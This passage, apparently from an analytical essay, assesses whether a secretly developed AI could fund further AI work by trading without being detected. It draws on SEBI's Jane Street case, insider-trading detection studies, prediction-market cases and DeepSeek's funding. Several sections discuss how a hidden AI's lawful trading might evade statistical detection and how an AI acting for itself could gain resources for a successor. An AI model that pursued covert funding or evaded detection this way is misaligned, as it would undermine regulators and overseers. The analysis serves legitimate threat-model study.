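The order states that trading profits "by themselves are certainly not an indication of any illegality". SEBI used profits only to decide where to look. It took the 30 days on which Jane Street had made the most from Bank Nifty options and examined in detail the trading on the 19 that were option expiry days. The 18 days it finally selected account for about an eighth of what Jane Street made in India during the 27-month period. SEBI said it had yet to investigate the rest of the profits, which might reflect anything from further manipulation to ordinary skill.

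Because SEBI chose the most profitable days, its method would leave out any days when Jane Street bought shares in the morning, sold them in the afternoon and lost money on its options. If Jane Street traded this way often, it would have had some days like that, and a fair test of whether the pattern was a scheme for making money would include them.

Some of the order's evidence on prices is also weaker than it looks. For each share, SEBI added up the differences between the price of each Jane Street purchase and the previous price. For ICICI Bank, whose shares cost about ₹990, the total was +₹1,653, compared with −₹1,659 for everyone else's trades. Jane Street's total is larger than the share price, so it clearly doesn't represent a lasting effect. Any firm that did nearly a quarter of the trading and was in a hurry to buy would get a large positive total, so the measure shows that Jane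 Street traded aggressively but not how far it moved the price.

The square-root law gives a rough idea of that. Jane Street's purchases on January 17 were about 6% of the day's trading in the shares and their futures. With a daily volatility of 2% and a Y of 1, they would have raised prices by about 0.5%. On a position of ₹32,115 crore, starting at a price 0.5% better is worth about ₹160 crore, or a fifth of the day's profit. The index fell 2.4% between its high and its close, so on this estimate most of the profit came from a fall that Jane Street did not cause. The estimate is crude because options close to expiry can gain or lose value much faster than the index moves. It also doesn't affect whether the trades were legal, since moving an index on purpose is an offence however little it earns.

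### The firm's defence

Jane Street denies manipulation. In 2025 it told its staff that the trades were ordinary index arbitrage, which means buying shares when options imply a higher price for them and selling the equivalent in options. That would explain why it bought shares and bet against them through options at the same time. SEBI's best reply is that the bet was too large. Simple arbitrage would need about as much in options as in shares, and Jane Street had seven times as much in options.

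Jane Street's lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI, that bank shares rose or fell regardless of what the firm did, and had risen when it was selling (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*). He also said that two earlier reports, one by the exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department, had found no evidence of manipulation. Both covered January 2023 to April 2024, which includes most of the days in SEBI's order (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). If he described the reports accurately, officials with complete records of the same trades reached opposite conclusions.

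The current dispute before the tribunal is over documents, and the tribunal has not yet considered whether Jane Street manipulated anything. Jane Street wants detailed order records, including who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI has called the amount of data "absurd" (VCCircle, 2026, *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking 'absurd' amount of data*) and argued that the firm has enough material to explain its trading (Business Standard, 2026, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*). On October 21, 2026, the tribunal finished hearing the arguments and reserved its decision (Business Standard, 2026, *Jane Street appeal*). Jane Street deposited the ₹4,843 crore long ago, which lifted the ban, but by early October it had not resumed trading in India.

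The lawsuit against Millennium therefore helped expose the strategy it was meant to protect. SEBI might have found the trades anyway, because it noticed the unusual expiry days itself in December 2024, and Jane Street's lawyer has referred to a complaint that SEBI received at about that time. But the strategy had been earning money since at least January 2023, and SEBI's order gives no sign that anyone there was investigating it before the newspapers mentioned India. A lab whose traders left for a competitor would face the same choice between giving up the secret and describing it in court.

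### Stolen news

Between 2010 and 2015, hackers based in Ukraine broke into companies that distribute press releases, and traders used the unpublished news to buy or short shares. The SEC put the profits at more than $100 million. The trading pattern helped expose the traders, because dozens of apparently unconnected people kept trading in the same companies shortly before their announcements. The SEC said its analytical software had detected this pattern.

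Vladislav Klyushin, who owned a technology company in Moscow, ran a similar scheme with several associates from 2018 to 2020. They stole unpublished earnings reports from two firms that help companies file documents with the SEC, and made about $93 million trading on them. Swiss police arrested him in 2021, and a jury in Boston convicted him in 2023. Part of the evidence was again statistical. The group traded overwhelmingly in companies that used one of the two filing firms, and a government expert put the chance of this being a coincidence at less than one in a trillion.

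That calculation tested whether the group's choice of companies made sense for someone without the stolen documents, and it did not depend on how much the group earned. An AI using only public data would have no reason to prefer the clients of a particular filing firm, so it would pass this test even if it made much larger profits than Klyushin. Investigators who were alerted by its profits might spend a long time looking for a nonexistent leak.

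### Prediction markets

Prediction market traders have also been noticed through public records of their bets. Polymarket takes bets in cryptocurrency and records each one on a public ledger. In October 2024, observers noticed that a few accounts were betting tens of millions of dollars on Donald Trump to win the US presidential election, which had moved the odds in his favour. Some suspected that the bets were meant to make him look popular. The accounts belonged to a French trader who called himself Théo. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had no political motive and believed the polls were wrong, partly because he had paid for his own polls, which asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote. He won about $85 million, a total that became clear only after analysts used the ledger to link more accounts to him.

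Of these cases, Théo's is the closest to that of a hidden AI, because his edge came from better research and was apparently lawful. While the market was still open, anyone could see his bets and roughly how much he stood to win on the public ledger, but not his surname or his polls. People guessed wrongly about his motive until he chose to explain it. Since he made essentially one bet, the result cannot show whether he was skilled or lucky.

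The cases of 2026 involve much smaller sums. In January, a new Polymarket account won more than $400,000 by betting that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, shortly before American forces captured him. The timing of the bets was immediately visible on the public ledger, and in April US prosecutors charged a soldier who had allegedly known about the operation. In February, Israeli prosecutors charged a reservist and a civilian with using military secrets to bet on Polymarket. Other users had already pointed out an account with a remarkable record of bets on Israeli strikes.

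Kalshi, a US competitor that knows its customers' names, punished a video editor who worked for the YouTube star MrBeast. He had bet only about $4,000 on what would happen in the star's videos, but he won so many unlikely bets that Kalshi's surveillance flagged him. A few wins at very long odds are as convincing statistically as hundreds of wins at even odds. A trader who makes many bets at close to even odds, as Medallion does, is less exposed to this kind of detection.

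### The cases that nobody found

The public knows about these traders only because somebody noticed them, so their cases cannot show how likely a trader is to escape notice.

Economists have tried to estimate how much insider trading goes unprosecuted. Patel and Putniņš (2021), in *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, collected 453 cases that US authorities prosecuted, all concerning mergers or quarterly earnings announcements between 1996 and 2016. They then jointly estimated the probability that someone trades illegally before an announcement and the probability that the authorities catch and prosecute such trading. Some factors help to separate the two probabilities. For example, more people might leak a merger when it has more advisers, while a larger budget helps the regulator catch those who do.

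Patel and Putniņš estimated that insider trading occurs before one in five mergers and one in 20 earnings announcements, and that the authorities detect and prosecute about 15% of it. That rate would mean nearly seven violations for every one prosecuted, though they claim only that there are at least four times as many violations as prosecutions. Detection was more likely when the price or trading volume had jumped before the announcement. The detection rate also rose over the two decades they studied, reaching about 30% for earnings announcements in 2016.

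Nobody can check these figures directly, and they depend on the model's assumptions about what makes people break the law and what gets them caught. A different method gives a broadly similar result. Patrick Augustin, Menachem Brenner and Marti Subrahmanyam looked for unusual options trading in the 30 days before mergers and concluded that up to a quarter of deals from 1996 to 2012 may have involved insider trading, according to PBS's *Study* (2014). Fewer than 5% of the deals led to litigation, and the SEC took just over two years on average to bring a case, according to The Conversation's *Insider trading part of one in four deals*. Patel and Putniņš point out that people who guessed a merger was likely can also cause unusual options trading, so the one-in-four figure may be too high.

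Manipulation may be even harder to catch. Patel and Putniņš cite an earlier estimate that authorities in the United States and Canada detect and prosecute only one in 300 attempts to manipulate a closing price. SEBI alleged this offence on six of the 21 days in its case.

The average suspicious trade in the options study made $1.6 million, and many insiders trade only once or twice. A hidden AI that earned billions would leave years of records with its brokers and the tax authorities, so an official would be far more likely to notice at some point how profitable it was. But if its trading was lawful, that official would have no case to bring. Patel and Putniņš attribute part of the improvement in detection to a programme, introduced in 2010, that pays people who report violations to the SEC. The programme pays them out of the penalties, so an employee who revealed a lawful trading AI would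 get nothing.

For the same reason, no one can estimate how many very profitable, lawful traders are still unknown. Patel and Putniņš could start from 453 prosecutions, but no court or regulator keeps a list of people it investigated and found to be simply skilled.

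## Whether the profits would pay for further AI development

An owner who traded undetected for years would still have to turn the money into better AI. One year of Medallion's profit, about $6.6 billion, would pay for the most expensive training run to date several times over, but would cover only about three days of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are spending on data centres and other equipment in 2026.

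### What AI development costs

A training run is the long computation that produces a model. The most expensive one up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as the run for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI.

A newcomer would need far more than the estimated cost of a training run, because the estimates count only the share of the chips' price that matches the time the run uses them. If a lab buys 100,000 chips for $4 billion, expects them to last four years and trains a model on them for three months, the run costs $250 million, but the lab has to spend $4 billion first. Most research computing also goes into work that comes before the final run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, of which only about $500 million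 went into the final runs for the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. A lab that is secretly ahead of everyone can't skip any of that work by copying what worked for others, as a competitor sometimes can.

The cost of staying at the front has also risen quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A year of Medallion's profit would have paid Anthropic's 2023 computing bill 15 times over, but would now pay for only two months. Financing a leading lab by trading was therefore much more realistic three years ago, and Anthropic's commitments suggest that it will become even less realistic. The company has signed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease agreements, nearly all for computing, and expects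 to incur about half of the cost by the end of 2030 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026)).

The largest technology companies spend even more. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total up to $740 billion, although some of the money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

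A secret project might need much less than this. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* puts the cost of an intelligence explosion between $70 million and $2 trillion, and takes $10 billion to $100 billion as its main scenario because that is "somewhere in the middle" on a logarithmic scale. The midpoint on that scale is about $12 billion, near the low end of the main scenario. The author calls the method naive, and the range is too wide to be much use as an estimate, since the top is almost 30,000 times the bottom.

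The table shows how long trading would take to pay for each of these. The last column uses Hudson River Trading's net profit of $7.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, an unusually good quarter.

| Cost | Amount | At $6.6 billion a year | At $7.4 billion a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very expensive training run | $0.5 billion | 4 weeks | 6 days |
| Secret intelligence explosion, low end | $10 billion | 1.5 years | 4 months |
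| Anthropic's computing for a year | $40 billion | 6 years | 16 months |
| Secret intelligence explosion, high end | $100 billion | 15 years | 3.4 years |
| Four companies' capital spending in 2026 | $740 billion | 112 years | 25 years |

Whether the fifth premise holds depends on whether the $10 billion row or the $100 billion row is closer to the truth, and nobody knows which is. A lab that already has its data centres might need even less than an extra $10 billion. The forum author expects most data centre construction to happen before the intelligence explosion starts. If so, the lab would have found the money for it before it had an AI good enough to earn any by trading.

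### How fast the money could grow

These times assume that the fund is already as large as it can usefully be. A new fund grows in two phases. At first it can reinvest everything it earns, so its capital compounds. Once it reaches capacity, its income stays roughly flat unless its forecasts improve or markets grow. If it starts with capital K, grows at a rate r until it reaches capacity C, and then earns P a year, the time it needs to collect an amount X is

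ln(C/K) / ln(1 + r) + X/P.

A fund that starts with $10 million and grows 66% a year would take 13.6 years to reach a capacity of $10 billion. Collecting $100 billion at $6.6 billion a year would then take another 15 years, for a total of almost 29. If the fund instead grows tenfold every year, it reaches capacity in three years. If it can then earn as much every quarter as Hudson River Trading did in its record quarter, it will have collected $100 billion after about six and a half years. The owner could also close the fund when it reaches capacity and spend the $10 billion of capital, which would pay for the low end of the forum author's range.

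The owner can hardly spend anything during the first phase. If the fund grows tenfold a year, a dollar withdrawn at the start would have become $1,000 three years later. So even a fund that does extremely well provides money for AI development only late.

Growing tenfold in a year means gaining about 0.9% every trading day, compared with 0.2% for a fund that gains 66% a year. No fund is publicly known to have grown tenfold a year for three years with a strategy that could absorb billions. But a fixed 66% is probably too pessimistic for a small fund with excellent forecasts. Under the square-root law, market impact takes two thirds of the potential profit at the most profitable size and almost none when trades are tiny. A fund that makes 66% at capacity could make nearly 200% a year while it was very small. Its growth would slow as its trades got larger, so it would need about seven years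 to go from $10 million to $10 billion. Medallion's early returns were far below 200% because its methods were still poor, and a small firm may also be unable to afford the best data and connections.

Forecasts of AI progress leave little time for trading profits to build up. Anthropic told investors that its models would soon be able to "dramatically" accelerate AI development, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*. Aschenbrenner's November letter to his investors forecast "full-on superintelligence in 2028". Both had a financial interest in their forecasts, and Aschenbrenner's timing has been costly before. But if they are even roughly right, the race will be over long before 2040, which is around when a fund that started with $10 million today and grew at 66% a year would reach capacity. A fund that grew tenfold each year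 would reach it at the end of 2029. Slow trading profits would matter more if AI progress stalled and the competition lasted for decades.

An owner who starts with $1 billion needs about four and a half years of 66% annual returns to reach $10 billion, a phase that an owner who starts with $10 billion can skip. Starting capital therefore matters nearly as much as the quality of the AI.

### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

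Trading has already paid for one important AI lab, DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, runs High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to forecast prices. In 2021 he began buying thousands of Nvidia chips (Ma, *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*, 2025). High-Flyer spent about 200 million yuan on its first supercomputer, Firefly I, which had 1,100 graphics chips. Two years later it raised its investment to 1 billion yuan for Firefly II, which had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips (暗涌Waves, *The Madness of High-Flyer*, 2023). Together, the two sums come to less than $200 million.

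Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 to develop general AI models. High-Flyer paid all of DeepSeek's research and computing bills for the first three years, and DeepSeek took no outside money, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026). In January 2025 DeepSeek's models became famous worldwide and American technology shares fell sharply, partly because the company had spent so little. DeepSeek said the final training run for one model cost less than $6 million, a figure that excludes earlier research and the price of the chips.

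High-Flyer could easily afford a lab of that size. Its funds returned an average of 56.6% in 2025, and it managed more than 70 billion yuan, or roughly $10 billion (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom*, 2026). Most of the gains belonged to clients, but FX Leaders' *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng’s Hedge Fund Soars 57% in 2025* (2026) cites an estimate that High-Flyer might have earned over $700 million in fees. Medallion is about the same size, but its owners keep nearly all of its profits, so they make roughly nine times that amount.

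By 2026 even this income was too small to fund DeepSeek, which raised about 51 billion yuan in June and about 100 billion in October, some $22 billion in total. At the estimated fees for 2025, High-Flyer would have needed more than 30 years to earn that much. The June round alone came to more than half of the 80 billion yuan that High-Flyer manages, most of which belongs to other people (Channelchek's *DeepSeek’s Founder Is Playing a Different Game With His Hedge Fund*). Liang put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into the June round, presumably in large part from his trading wealth.

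Huxiu gives two reasons why Liang changed his mind about outside investors. DeepSeek planned to run its own data centres, which would have been hard to finance from High-Flyer's resources alone. It was also losing researchers. Ten of the nearly 300 people credited in its April report on a new model had already left, and larger companies were offering high pay to others. DeepSeek's staff held options on its shares, but no outsider had ever bought shares, so nobody knew what the options were worth until the funding rounds set a price.

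A hidden lab would have trouble keeping its researchers. The hedge fund Renaissance Technologies kept its own by letting them invest in its Medallion fund, which paid them in cash every year. A lab that spent its trading profits on chips would have less cash to share, and it could not show its researchers a market price for their shares.

High-Flyer's case supports the fifth premise at a small scale. Trading profits paid for three years of serious research, which produced models that worried much larger competitors. But High-Flyer earned the money without a superhuman AI and spent it openly. Liang explained his plans in an interview in May 2023, when DeepSeek was just starting, and the article gave the number of chips and their cost.

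### Trading firms with computing clusters

Other trading firms are now buying computers on a similar or larger scale. Hudson River Trading's head of AI, Iain Dunning, said the firm's computing capacity would increase dramatically in 2027, Hedgeweek reported. XTX Markets, a London firm that trades using machine learning, announced in early 2025 that it would spend more than €1 billion on data centres in Finland. It already had over 25,000 graphics chips for research.

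These firms mainly want better price forecasts, and a model that predicts the next hour of trading is of little use for writing software or doing science. But their chips are general-purpose, and High-Flyer's history suggests that a trading firm can turn into an AI lab within a few years. The richest firms could afford to do this. Hudson River Trading's second-quarter profit was about 75% of Anthropic's third-quarter spending on computing.

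No American or European trading firm is known to have tried to build a leading AI model with its profits, which suggests that money is not the main obstacle. The owners may prefer to keep the profits, and they would have to hire researchers away from labs that pay extremely well. Or they may expect to buy access to the labs' best models for much less than it costs to build them.

### Whether a leading lab needs the money

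The leading labs can raise very large sums openly. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its initial public offering in November raised more than $100 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic IPO breaks records, raises $81.3 billion at $83 per share* (Manasvi, 2026) gives a lower figure, which may leave out some of the $26 billion that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to invest. A fund like Medallion would need 15 years to earn what Anthropic raised in that offering.

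Anthropic's customers paid it $17 billion in the third quarter, 11 times as much as a year earlier. But a lab has to spend much of its revenue on running its models, so its operating income is a fairer comparison with trading profits. Deutscher reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating income for the quarter, which leaves out share-based pay and charitable donations, was $2.5 billion. Hudson River Trading made almost three times as much in the previous quarter. So Mollick is right that excellent trading can be more profitable than selling access to a model, even at the scale of the most successful AI company.

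But visible revenue benefits a lab beyond the profit it brings in, because it also raises the company's value. Anthropic's yearly revenue, projected from its latest results, was $81 billion at the end of October, and investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, or 18 times its revenue. At that ratio, another $1 billion of yearly revenue adds about $18 billion to the company's value, and the company can sell new shares at the higher price. Hidden trading profits don't raise the share price, because investors don't know about them.

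More money would also not immediately buy more computing power. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. In the third quarter it needed more than it had booked and took a $5 billion charge for buying hardware at short notice. A lab in that position is short of chips and electricity and would have to outbid other buyers for both.

OpenAI has a better reason to want trading profits. Dina reports that OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 but will still spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in, a shortfall about 80% larger than it had forecast. It has given investors extra time to join a $20 billion funding round, and its lack of a credit rating from the main agencies makes borrowing expensive. Medallion's profit would cover about 15% of the shortfall, and four quarters like Hudson River Trading's best one would cover two thirds. Nothing suggests that OpenAI trades,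 but its position shows that even a famous lab can run short of willing investors.

### What trading would cost the lab

A lab that traded would have to divert some computing power from research or customers. How much is uncertain, but forecasting share prices over days may not take much. If the AI made a forecast for each of 1,000 companies on each of 250 trading days, the computing would cost $25 million a year at $100 per forecast, or $250 million at $1,000 per forecast. The trader in the earlier example earned $1.7 billion from the same number of forecasts.

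The computing power would have to earn more in trading than it does elsewhere. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in roughly $1.70 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. At that rate, a tenth of its yearly computing budget, about $4 billion, supports around $6.8 billion of revenue, almost the same as Medallion's profit. Trading would be the better use of the lab's computers if matching Medallion's profit took less than a tenth of them. The actual threshold is somewhat lower, because part of the computing budget goes to research, which brings in no revenue yet.

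Once AI can speed up AI research, an extra month's lead might then be worth more than any trading profit. But trading would probably need only a small part of a lab's computing power, so the lab might well do both trading and research.

Investors and parent companies would be a bigger difficulty. Alphabet, which owns DeepMind, plans to spend up to $205 billion this year. A trading arm as profitable as Medallion would pay for about 3% of that, and Alphabet would be risking much larger businesses for it. Banks and hedge funds that buy AI services would worry about giving their documents to a company that traded against them. Google let DeepMind's earlier trading project lapse when far less was at stake.

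Investors might accept trading profits but object to losses. A lab that lost $15 billion in a month, as Jane Street did in July, would lose the equivalent of more than four months of Anthropic's computing budget. Anthropic's founders could perhaps ignore complaints, since, according to Mowshowitz, a special class of shares lets them largely control the company. But going public makes it much harder for a lab to hide how much it earns, because a listed company that left billions of dollars of profit out of its published results would be committing fraud.

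### Who needs covert money

A leading lab could start trading at full capacity immediately, since Anthropic's cash in October was 13 times what the Medallion fund holds. A lab with that much money has little need to earn more in secret, and the investors who provided it now expect regular accounts. A lab that could no longer raise money would have a stronger motive but less capital to start with.

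A state with its own budget hardly needs the profits. The United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year, so the forum author's $100 billion is about a tenth of that. China can also use state money openly. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part in the October round. A government that wanted to hide spending from its legislature could usually use a secret military budget, with less risk of losing the money than by trading.

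A small team that made a breakthrough would have the strongest motive to raise money by trading, because it would lack capital and showing the AI to big investors would give away the secret. It could probably still find a few backers. Aschenbrenner raised $225 million without any experience of managing money. A fund that started with that much would reach $10 billion in seven and a half years if it grew 66% a year, or in about 20 months if it grew tenfold each year. It is doubtful that a small team could make the breakthrough, since frontier research now costs billions, but a cheap new method might change that.

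A sanctioned state also has a strong motive, and it may have capital. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. But identity checks would stop such a state from openly depositing that money with a large broker. Trading profits would also not solve its main problem, which is getting advanced chips, because the countries that impose the sanctions control most of the supply.

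DeepSeek's experience shows that a company facing export controls can have plenty of money and still be unable to get enough chips. It found the money within months for its plan to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. But Huxiu reports that Huawei could offer it only about 16,000, while the big Chinese internet companies were getting more than 100,000 each. Liang estimated that it takes four Huawei chips to do the work of one from Nvidia. By September, Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan for each chip, 20% to 50% more than two months before. At 250,000 yuan each, the 160,000 chips would cost 40 billion yuan, about 33 times as much as both Firefly computers.

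An AI acting for itself would probably start with no capital. It might not need to build a data centre, because keeping only a few copies of itself running would take far less money than a lab spends. If a bank or fund had given it an account to trade, it would have plenty of capital, but the profits would belong to the bank or fund. Taking them would be theft, and accountants are much better at noticing missing money than at explaining why a trade succeeded. An AI that wanted its developer to build a more powerful successor would not have to steal anything if it made money for the developer and the developer spent the profits on AI.

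### Why the spending is easier to see

A trader's profit comes in small amounts from thousands of people, but spending it on AI concentrates it in a few very large contracts. Google and Broadcom account for almost a third of Anthropic's infrastructure commitments, according to Deutscher, and Anthropic's agreements with Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX are worth more than $100 billion each. Suppliers signing contracts that large want to know who the customer is and whether it can pay.

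Electricity is just as hard to buy anonymously. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much power as 800,000 American homes. The grid operator has to plan for it years ahead, the local authority has to approve the buildings, and neighbours can see the construction.

Much of what outsiders know about DeepSeek's expansion comes from the evidence that spending and fundraising ordinarily leave. At the end of April 2026, it advertised for data-centre engineers in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. More detailed reports of a gigawatt data centre in the region followed in September. Details of a private meeting with investors leaked in July, and Liang paused the second funding round to negotiate more quietly. DeepSeek had still not described that round in November, when company registration records revealed many of the investors, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial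 Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

An observer who finds a large new data centre will ask who is paying for it. If the owner is an unknown company with no products, famous investors or obvious income, the observer has reason to investigate the trading profits that funded it. A small team or a sanctioned state would therefore be most exposed once it had enough money to build a data centre and began spending it.

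An established lab would attract much less suspicion. Such labs already spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing, and an extra $6.6 billion would increase Anthropic's bill by about a sixth. The forum author points out that a data centre running secret AI researchers looks much like one serving ordinary customers. To detect the secret work, an outsider would have to estimate how much computing power the lab's public products needed and notice that the lab had far more, using figures that labs don't normally publish.

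Trading firms also have an ordinary explanation for owning thousands of chips. High-Flyer told a Chinese publication how many it had, and the article described the firm as an AI giant that few people saw. Most people outside China first heard of High-Flyer 20 months later, when DeepSeek's models were already competing with the best American ones.
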